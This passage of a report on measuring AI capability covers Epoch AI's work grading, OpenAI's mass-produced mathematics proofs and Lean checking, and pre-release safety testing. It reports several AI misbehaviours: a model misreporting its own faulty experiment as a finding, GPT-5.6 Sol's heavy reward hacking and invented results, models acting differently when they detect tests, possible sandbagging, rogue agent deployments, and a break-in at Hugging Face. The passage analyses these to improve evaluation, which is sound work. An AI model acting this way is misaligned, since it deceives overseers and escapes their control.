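Hong reported another round on 17 November, again with six models, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). By then Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it, according to Zvi in *AI #195*. The table covers both months.

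| Model | Capability (ECI) | Average score on Epoch AI's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | about 174 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | 82% |

In October, Astra was three points ahead on the index and tied on the work. In November the two were level on the index and 17 points apart on the work. Between the two rounds, Astra gained about five points on the index and nothing on the tasks. (Epoch AI changed its statistical method on 4 November, so part of the movement on the index may not be real.)

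No model met the employee standard on any task in November, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI would expect of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

The index distinguishes models better when they differ more. On Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was six to seven months behind the leaders. In the October tests, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, that the leading closed models handled fairly well. One would expect this if the common factor is real but too coarse to separate models of similar ability.

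### Mistakes that an outsider would miss

The most instructive failure in the October round came from a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set their token budgets so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. Someone reading only the write-up would have seen a specific number and a plausible conclusion. To catch the mistake, a grader had to know that models need tokens to reason before they answer, and to suspect the setup when so many runs ended without one.

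In the graphic design task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a chart with too much information. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. A grader can use a rubric to check whether the numbers are correct and the axes have labels, but a designer has to judge whether a reader would understand the point.

Ho's experiment in February had produced similar cases. Claude Code built a working website for the economic model, with graphs and adjustable settings, but many of its forecasts differed widely from the real model's. A visitor would have had no reason to doubt them, but Ho knew what the real model predicted and saw that the copy's economic growth figures were far too low. In the article, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that forecasters had underestimated progress in cybersecurity because the subject had received less public attention,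 which sounded reasonable, but Ho could find nothing to support it. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, he still thought it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch.

The models in the November round tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to recognise which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any plan to replace the graders with a machine judge.

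Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its hand-graded tests because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. The staff now partly automate that step. Epoch AI had to check the charts against its own standard before it could decide to stop making them by hand, because a public benchmark could have shown only that models were getting better at charts.

If Epoch AI removes each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The finding that no model met the standard on any task is then partly a result of these removals, and the average score understates progress. A count of the tasks removed so far would be useful.

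### How much weight 11 tasks can bear

The 17-point gap is large, but it is based on only 11 tasks. Its uncertainty depends on how much the difference between the two models varied from task to task. If that difference had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval would be about 17 ± 10 points, and Fable's lead would be fairly secure. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval would be about 17 ± 17 points, and the lead could almost be explained by which tasks Epoch AI happened to choose. Each task was also attempted only once, so a single unlucky run can change the gap a lot.

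The graders may also have been biased. They may know which outputs came from a model, and often which model, and they are judging whether software can do their own jobs. That could make them harsher on AI in general, but it explains the gap between two AI models less convincingly, especially since the models' predecessors scored level in Epoch AI's October grades. A preference for Claude's style of writing or design could still have favoured Fable. Having two people grade the same work separately would show how much the grades depend on the grader. In EuroExec, agreement between experts was modest.

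Epoch AI has little obvious reason to exaggerate the result, which makes the index, one of its best-known products, look less useful. Other people's experience also fits the result. Zvi, a commentator who collects users' reactions to new models, wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Most of the feedback he had seen was negative. Colleagues' requests usually require working out what someone wants, a skill that benchmark questions with definite answers hardly test. Users' complaints are not a measurement, but these come from people who do many kinds of work, while the Epoch Automation Reports cover only one employer.

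Epoch AI is also an unusual employer, a small institute whose staff write about AI. A model that is poor at designing AI experiments might be good at handling insurance claims. The 17-point gap shows that models tied on the index can perform very differently in one workplace, but not that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general. Two pairs of models are too few to establish how closely the index tracks work quality. To estimate that, Epoch AI would need to grade perhaps 20 models of varying strength on the same tasks, including several with similar index scores.

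Ho proposes that people in many other fields repeat the exercise with their own work. This would take fewer expert hours than one might think. At an hour per output, grading six models on 11 tasks would take one employer 66 hours. A hundred employers would need 6,600 hours to grade 1,100 tasks, plus time to write the rubrics. The graders would already know the work and which mistakes matter. Some employers would be stricter than others, but if they all tested the same models, the formula behind the index could account for this by giving each employer's tasks their own difficulty.

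## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts and checking by computer

Epoch AI's staff could grade a model's chart because they already knew what a good one looked like. An unsolved mathematics problem has no known answer to compare the model's work with. Experts spend little time before the test, since they only have to choose the problems. Most of the work comes afterwards, when someone has to check whether the model's proof is right.

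In 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 of those problems. One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had only been able to exclude zeros from a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows, but the model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

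### How the test worked

OpenAI expanded its tests on open problems after its existing mathematics benchmarks saturated, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model usually got one prompt per problem, telling it to find a full solution even if the problem was open. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. The zeta function result probably took far more computing than the average.

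The simplest success rate is 372 out of 4,000, or 9.3%, but the rate depends on what counts as a success. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions in special cases for another 27%. About 42% came with a computer-checked proof.

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published a solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
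| OpenAI claims a full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A computer has checked the main result | about 156 | 3.9% |

These figures don't measure how often the model can solve open problems in general, because OpenAI has not explained how it chose the 4,000. The model would probably solve a smaller share of famous conjectures than of minor questions from recent papers. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The model is unlikely to have become five times worse, so the choice of problems probably explains most of the difference.

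OpenAI also limited the manuscripts to results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems too. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, because they found these questions too specific, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. If it did, it could have chosen questions it was able to answer.

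Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The list would show evaluators which kinds of mathematics the model still can't do, and other companies could try their models on the same problems. Sutherland also says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can run the model. His caution applies to the success rate and the cost but not to the proofs, which are right or wrong however many attempts they took.

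### What a referee does

Mathematicians normally check a new proof by refereeing. A journal editor sends the paper to one or more specialists, who try to check that each statement follows from earlier ones, that the cited theorems apply, and that the argument covers every case. They also judge whether the result is new and interesting enough to publish.

Checking a major result usually takes months or even years, and sometimes the referees never finish. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify the whole proof, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express.

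If a specialist needed 40 hours to read each of OpenAI's manuscripts, the 719 that remain after three withdrawals would take 28,760 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. At the almost $100 an hour that GPQA paid its experts, each review would cost about $4,000, at least four times the estimated cost of the computing. Journals rarely pay referees, so in practice the limit is how much time specialists are willing to give. Forty hours is also too little for the longest papers, such as the 199-page one on the zeta function.

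Some of the manuscripts rely on results in others, which makes them harder to referee one at a time. One 62-page paper argues that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The argument uses two other new results from the same release, so a referee who finds no fault in the 62 pages still can't be sure of the conclusion.

### The sign error and what people have read since

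On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an obsolete citation. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had been checked by computer.

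Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found it in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. If OpenAI's audit covered all the papers, the company has probably removed the errors that were easiest to find. Many more errors may remain if outsiders found this one within a day, because they could have read only a few of the papers in that time.

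OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, but this isn't an error rate because nobody had read most of them closely. Zvi argues that OpenAI's own checking must be pretty good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and have found few. This argument is reasonable for the famous results, which attracted the most readers, but weaker for the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered only seven relevant, and that a computer had checked just one. Another number theorist, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found it overwhelming just to go through the summaries, which fill about 40 pages. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious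 ones.

Poor writing makes the manuscripts slower to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, although Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought other people's work was better cited in the papers he saw. Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so hard to understand that he would have rejected it as a referee, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026).

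Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence about the proof, because a public model was judging the work of a stronger, unreleased one. Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge weaker than the model it grades can save little expert time.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. Leonardo de Moura developed it at Microsoft Research in 2013. A short example in slides by de Moura concerns the fact that the square of an odd number is odd. Checking it involves four steps:

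1. The author defines "odd". A whole number *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = 2*k* + 1.
2. The author writes the statement: if *n* is odd, then *n* × *n* is odd.
3. The author writes the proof. By the definition, it has to supply a whole number *m* such that *n* × *n* = 2*m* + 1. Since (2*k* + 1)² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1, the number *m* = 2*k*² + 2*k* works.
4. A small program called the kernel checks every inference against the basic rules of logic. If the author had supplied *m* = 2*k*² − 2*k* by mistake, the two sides would not match and the kernel would reject the proof.

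A referee can overlook a wrong sign on page 140, but Lean's kernel checks every line in the same way. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too long for anyone to read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker and declared full confidence in the proof the next day.

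About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs when the manuscripts came out, and OpenAI said it would add more as it obtained them. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the checked manuscripts first. Those covered about 156 problems, and mathematicians would have known from the start that the proofs were sound.

### What experts still have to check

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that the statement is the intended one. If the example had accidentally defined "odd" as *n* = *k* + 1, without the 2, every whole number from 1 upwards would count as odd. The theorem would still be called "the square of an odd number is odd", and Lean would accept a correct proof of it, but the proof would only show that the square of a positive number is positive. To catch the mistake, someone who knows what "odd" means has to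 read the definition.

Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem usually takes much less time than refereeing the proof. The formal statement of the zeta function result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean code. An expert can check those nine lines instead of 199 pages. If each comparison takes two hours on average, all 156 would take 312 hours. Refereeing a paper for each, at 40 hours per paper, would take 6,240 hours. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

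The comparison is harder when the library lacks the necessary definitions, because someone has to write them and experts have to check them too. Until recently, one of the biggest gaps was algebraic geometry, which studies shapes defined by equations. In November, the company Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had translated the Stacks Project, a standard reference on the subject, into Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents turned about 7,654 pages into some 16 million lines of code.

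In September, OpenAI published a solution, with a Lean proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper, so a mathematician who studies the paper is not studying the argument that the computer checked. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

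The second case concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. OpenAI said it had proved that the theory exists, which is part of another million-dollar prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects that the official problem description explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved, unless the proof also establishes further properties. Running the Lean code again can't settle this dispute, so a person has to compare the theorem with the prize rules.

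### How quickly models can write Lean code

People used to write almost all Lean proofs by hand, which was too slow for most research. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of 40 hours per page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook guesses that a page of research takes 20 times as much work, which gives 132,800 hours for OpenAI's 166-page paper on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's system took 17 hours. Even without the factor of 20, the work would have taken people 6,640 hours, or more than three years for one person working full-time.

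Anthropic's Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a task Anthropic had expected to take several years. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and people gave only occasional high-level guidance, according to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. Anthropic had tried several times before succeeding.

These individual successes don't show how often such attempts fail. More than half of OpenAI's October results still had no Lean proof, although a model can apparently formalise a 166-page paper in less than a day. Missing definitions may explain some of this, and OpenAI may not have tried every paper yet. Some attempts may also have failed because the written proof had a gap. If so, the papers without Lean code are more likely to be wrong than the ones with it, and experts should read them first. OpenAI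 could help by reporting which papers it tried and failed to formalise.

### Whether a result is new or important

A correct proof may repeat a known result. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers said GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the solutions were already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, said "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Finding the old papers was useful, but it is a different ability from solving an unsolved problem. An evaluator who takes problems from such a list has to search the literature before treating a correct answer as a discovery.

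Partial overlap is harder to detect. OpenAI's Astra model worked on a later set of problems, and OpenAI said there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts who went through the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. They needed days of reading and a good knowledge of the field to notice this.

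Importance is even more a matter of judgement. Leech and colleagues report that the October release covers 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models compiled that ranking. Buzzard considered fewer than a quarter of the papers he looked at to be relevant. A count of 372 problems gives a famous conjecture the same weight as a question that only a few specialists have ever asked.

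### FrontierMath: Open Problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check, addresses some of these difficulties. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the pilot version includes only problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that the problems are grouped into several tiers of significance, based on the opinions of mathematicians, including an editorial board. Experts therefore judge a problem's importance once, before any model attempts it, and solving a problem in a higher tier counts as a greater achievement. Because the list is fixed in advance, readers can also see which problems a model failed to solve.

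The benchmark can include only some kinds of mathematics because a program must be able to check the solutions. A program may be able to check a counterexample quickly, for instance by confirming that particular numbers break a supposed rule. But showing that a rule holds for infinitely many numbers takes a proof, because a program can't try them all. Only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's release, or 21%, were counterexamples. Evaluators could include more general statements by asking for Lean proofs, but experts would then have to write and check the formal statements.

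Unsolved problems have no answer key that could contain errors or leak into a model's training data. But each problem works as a test only until someone publishes a solution, because a later model may have learned the solution in training or may find it online. For example, improving on the limit of 7/8 in OpenAI's result on the zeta function would have been an excellent test on 6 October, but Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis settled the question only 45 days later.

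This also makes it hard to compare models over time. Suppose one model solves five of 50 problems in July, and another solves five of the remaining 45 in October. The second model may be better, because the first probably solved the easiest problems, but it couldn't be fairly tested on those five. To compare the two, evaluators would have to give both models the same problems before any of the solutions became public. They could keep the solutions secret and reuse the problems, but mathematicians would then have to wait for results they had sought for years.

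## Safety tests before a model is released

A correct proof of an open conjecture shows that a model can do mathematics at that level, even if it failed to solve many other problems. But before releasing a model, a developer often has to argue that it can't do something, such as give someone decisive help with a biological weapon. Developers usually make this argument in a system card, a document that describes a model and the tests behind the decision to release it. Gaps in coverage matter more here than in a test of office work, because the model could be capable of a dangerous task that nobody tested.

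### Why failed attempts prove so little

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little computing power. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on ARC-AGI-3 after OpenAI changed two harness settings.

Evaluators can also miss an ability by chance. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. Evaluators who try 50 times have about a 60% chance of seeing only failures. Someone who can make 1,000 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, is almost certain to succeed. Random sampling does not solve this problem, because it estimates average performance, and an attacker needs only one approach that works.

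### What a developer has to assume

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what it takes to get from failed tests to a claim of safety. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it fails, they infer that it lacks the dangerous ability. That inference rests on three assumptions:

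1. The evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous task. If evaluators test whether a model can write break-in software, for instance, a model that fails might still get into a network by persuading an employee to share a password.
3. The evaluators got the best performance out of the model that anyone could.

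Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people. Developers can hire specialists who know what a malicious expert would know, and they can give evaluators a version without safety training while the public gets a restricted one. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify the assumptions for harm that an AI system causes on its own initiative. Such a system might find ways to cause harm that no person has considered, or deliberately do badly on the tests.

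Claims about the next model need further assumptions. Developers look for precursor abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they see them. This works only if the precursors come early enough for someone to run the tests before the dangerous abilities appear.

Developers have started to state some of these assumptions. In its argument on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that "threat modeling is sufficient" and that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It devotes about two pages to the first claim and nine to the second. One limitation it lists is that abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

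Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions to outside experts. They say nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions, so the rule would in effect halt development of the most capable systems. A developer can avoid part of the burden of proof by assuming that a model has a dangerous ability and restricting its use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two forms. Fable, the public one, has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. But Anthropic then has to show that nobody can get around the safeguards, and failed attempts to do so can't prove that either.

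### Days instead of weeks

Outside testers have little time to look for a success. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some were getting days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to get. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and the company capped how much they could use it. If a test consists of 1,000 one-hour runs, a tester who can do 100 at once finishes in ten hours, but one limited to five at once needs more than eight days.

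New test material has become expensive too. EquiStamp, a company that runs evaluations, received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, says he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, at least eight times what GPQA cost. A responsible tester would also want the software makers to fix the flaws, which would make the tasks much less useful.

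Testing a model on known flaws takes much less work. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test uses 1,829 public vulnerabilities, and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The model may have read about some of these flaws in training, so the score could exaggerate its ability to find new ones. But a score this high can't support the claim that the model lacks that ability.

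Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says testing periods are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. A tester with a legal right to two weeks of testing could insist on getting the full time.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Even with good access, evaluators may not get a usable measurement. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual restrictions), and access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks.

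METR ran the model on its suite of software tasks and detected more reward hacking, or cheating, than in any public model it had run in the same harness. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
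| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the suite's reliable range |

Suppose that in 20 attempts at the longest tasks, a model succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly eight times and cheats eight times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the evaluators drop the attempts that involved cheating, and 60% if cheating counts as success. At 60%, the model succeeds in more than half of its attempts at even the longest tasks, so those tasks no longer set an upper limit on its horizon. In METR's actual data, dropping the attempts that involved cheating left several of the most informative long tasks with no results.

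METR's usual rule suits a customer who wants to know how often the model will do the work as requested. It is less suitable for showing that a model lacks an ability. A model that cheated on a task might still have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be far too low. Finding and exploiting faults in a test is also a skill that matters for safety.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on the developer's own tests and partly on the expectation that progress will stay smooth, which is one of the things a safety test is supposed to check.

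The cheating also gave METR's reviewers more runs to check, though METR does not report how many hours this took. If 200 of 1,000 runs looked suspicious and two reviewers each spent half an hour on every suspicious run, the review would take 200 hours of work in total. That would occupy five people for a full week, which is longer than some testers now get with a model.

METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

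OpenAI partly solves the problem of choosing tasks by sampling real conversations with an earlier model and having the new model respond instead, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This gives evaluators something close to a sampling frame for ordinary use. In about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees, Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as inventing research results. The method works well for estimating common kinds of misbehaviour, but it will probably miss a rare attempt at something catastrophic, since few past conversations contain one.

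A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested. OpenAI cautions that this could mean Sol recognised tests less often, or that it recognised them without saying so. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to say they suspected a test. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

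METR draws a similar conclusion about misbehaviour in general. It found OpenAI's reports of Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because they show that the company can detect it. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

### What replaces a saturated test

Anthropic's safety policy required stronger protections for a model at "ASL-4", the fourth of its AI safety levels. One criterion for this level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Earlier models had scored low enough on a set of automatic tests to rule this out, but in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached the maximum score. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model met the criterion, and they said it did not.

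It was reasonable to survey the researchers, because they knew what the job involves and people who work with a model often notice weaknesses that no benchmark covers. A survey also takes very little time. But the 16 researchers worked at the same company and used the same model, so their answers were not 16 independent tests. They also had an interest in the answer, because a yes could have slowed down their employer's release. Outsiders also can't check an opinion as they can check a piece of work. Epoch AI applied a similar standard, that of its own employees, by grading finished tasks. If each of the 16 researchers had spent four hours grading tasks this way, Anthropic would have had 64 hours of grading to support its answer.

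Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Anthropic already treats its leading models as having reached CB-1, so it no longer has to rule out that ability. In November 2026, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

Part of the evidence came from people who used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific projects, including one scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare-earth elements. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that without the model, people would have needed 15 working days to produce the Mythos reports and 8.4 to produce the Opus 5.5 reports. Across the two scenarios, 27 of 32 participants thought they could not have finished within 16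 hours without Mythos. However, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only loosely relevant and overstated the novelty of its small variations on existing work.

So Mythos saved experts a great deal of time on plans that probably would not have worked. Weighing the two findings takes judgement, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. He still agrees with its decision because the improvement over earlier models was modest, though he rejects its decision on a separate threshold for automating AI research. He thinks someone will eventually find a way around these models' typical failures, and he is not convinced that this kind of exercise would reveal it in advance.

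The exercise relies on the same assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart describe. A phage project is presumably a harmless proxy for making a weapon, and its value depends on how similar the difficulties are. The teams also reported significant operational problems, some of which came from the software around the model. Better software could fix those without any change to the model, so the low feasibility scores may understate what the model can do.

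### A trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial compares people who have the model with similar people who do not, which neither the survey nor the biology exercise did. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes one that ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Participants then attempted practical tasks in a real laboratory. Together, the tasks served as a proxy for the skills needed to work with viruses.

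Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no significant difference. The trial is much better evidence than a quiz on laboratory methods, because a person who knows the right procedure can still fail to carry it out in the lab.

With so few successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the AI group, and a 6-point increase would nearly double the completion rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The result rules out a very large benefit for novices from those models, but not a moderate one. It does not apply to experts like those in Anthropic's exercise.

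The results appeared about six months after the laboratory work ended, in the same month that Claude Opus 4.6 was released. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, leading models had gained roughly 9 points since the trial began. Researchers could shorten the writing and review, but the laboratory work would still take beginners weeks. A developer with only a few days before a release can't run such a trial on the new model, so it has to argue that the result for an older model still applies.

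### How outdated the models in academic studies are

The trial at least has "mid-2025" in its title, but many academic studies make it much harder to tell which models their conclusions cover. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated a language model. For 12,668 of these, they used Epoch AI's index to compare the model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

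The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate, not counting publication time. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Some researchers used an older model, and others chose a smaller, cheaper version when the same company already offered a stronger one.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of testing, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the rest. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, though the typical paper was still behind. The estimated dates may exaggerate the lag, or researchers who report their dates may also tend to use newer models.

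Readers often can't tell when a conclusion about AI rests on tests of a weak model or a limited setup. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about particular models. Of the full-text papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether extended reasoning was on. A policymaker could therefore read that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" when the researchers had tested a small, cheap model with no tools and no extended reasoning.

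Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, and they point out that an outdated result isn't necessarily wrong, since a newer model might fail too. The lag mostly affects negative findings. If an old model could do something, a newer, stronger one probably can too, but an old model's failure is only weak evidence that newer ones will fail. They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting the model, its settings and the date, which would take researchers very little time. They also want funders to pay for access to current models.

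### Testing earlier and giving auditors more access

Some evaluators want outsiders to test models during training instead of just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. In July, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test.

Testing earlier would give evaluators more time, but they would have more versions of the model to test. If each of the 32 participants in Anthropic's biology exercise worked for 16 hours, one round took 512 hours. Five rounds during training would take 2,560 hours, not counting the graders' time. Practice alone would improve participants' results on a repeated scenario, so each round would need new people or new scenarios. Developers could save expert time by running automatic tests throughout training and calling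 in experts only when scores jumped, but this requires tests on which the model doesn't already score near the maximum.

The other main proposal is to audit companies instead of single models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot of this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how employees used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. Testers who see only a finished model shortly before its release could not have investigated this.

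The assessment period lasted four weeks. If six auditors had worked on it full-time, they would have spent 960 hours, or 240 per company, before writing the report. The companies' own experts also have to contribute. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. At two hours per answer, this would have taken its staff around 50 hours. Both figures are small compared with the thousands of hours behind a large benchmark, and one audit can cover several models at once. The main shortage is of people who can do the work and whom both the companies and the public trust.

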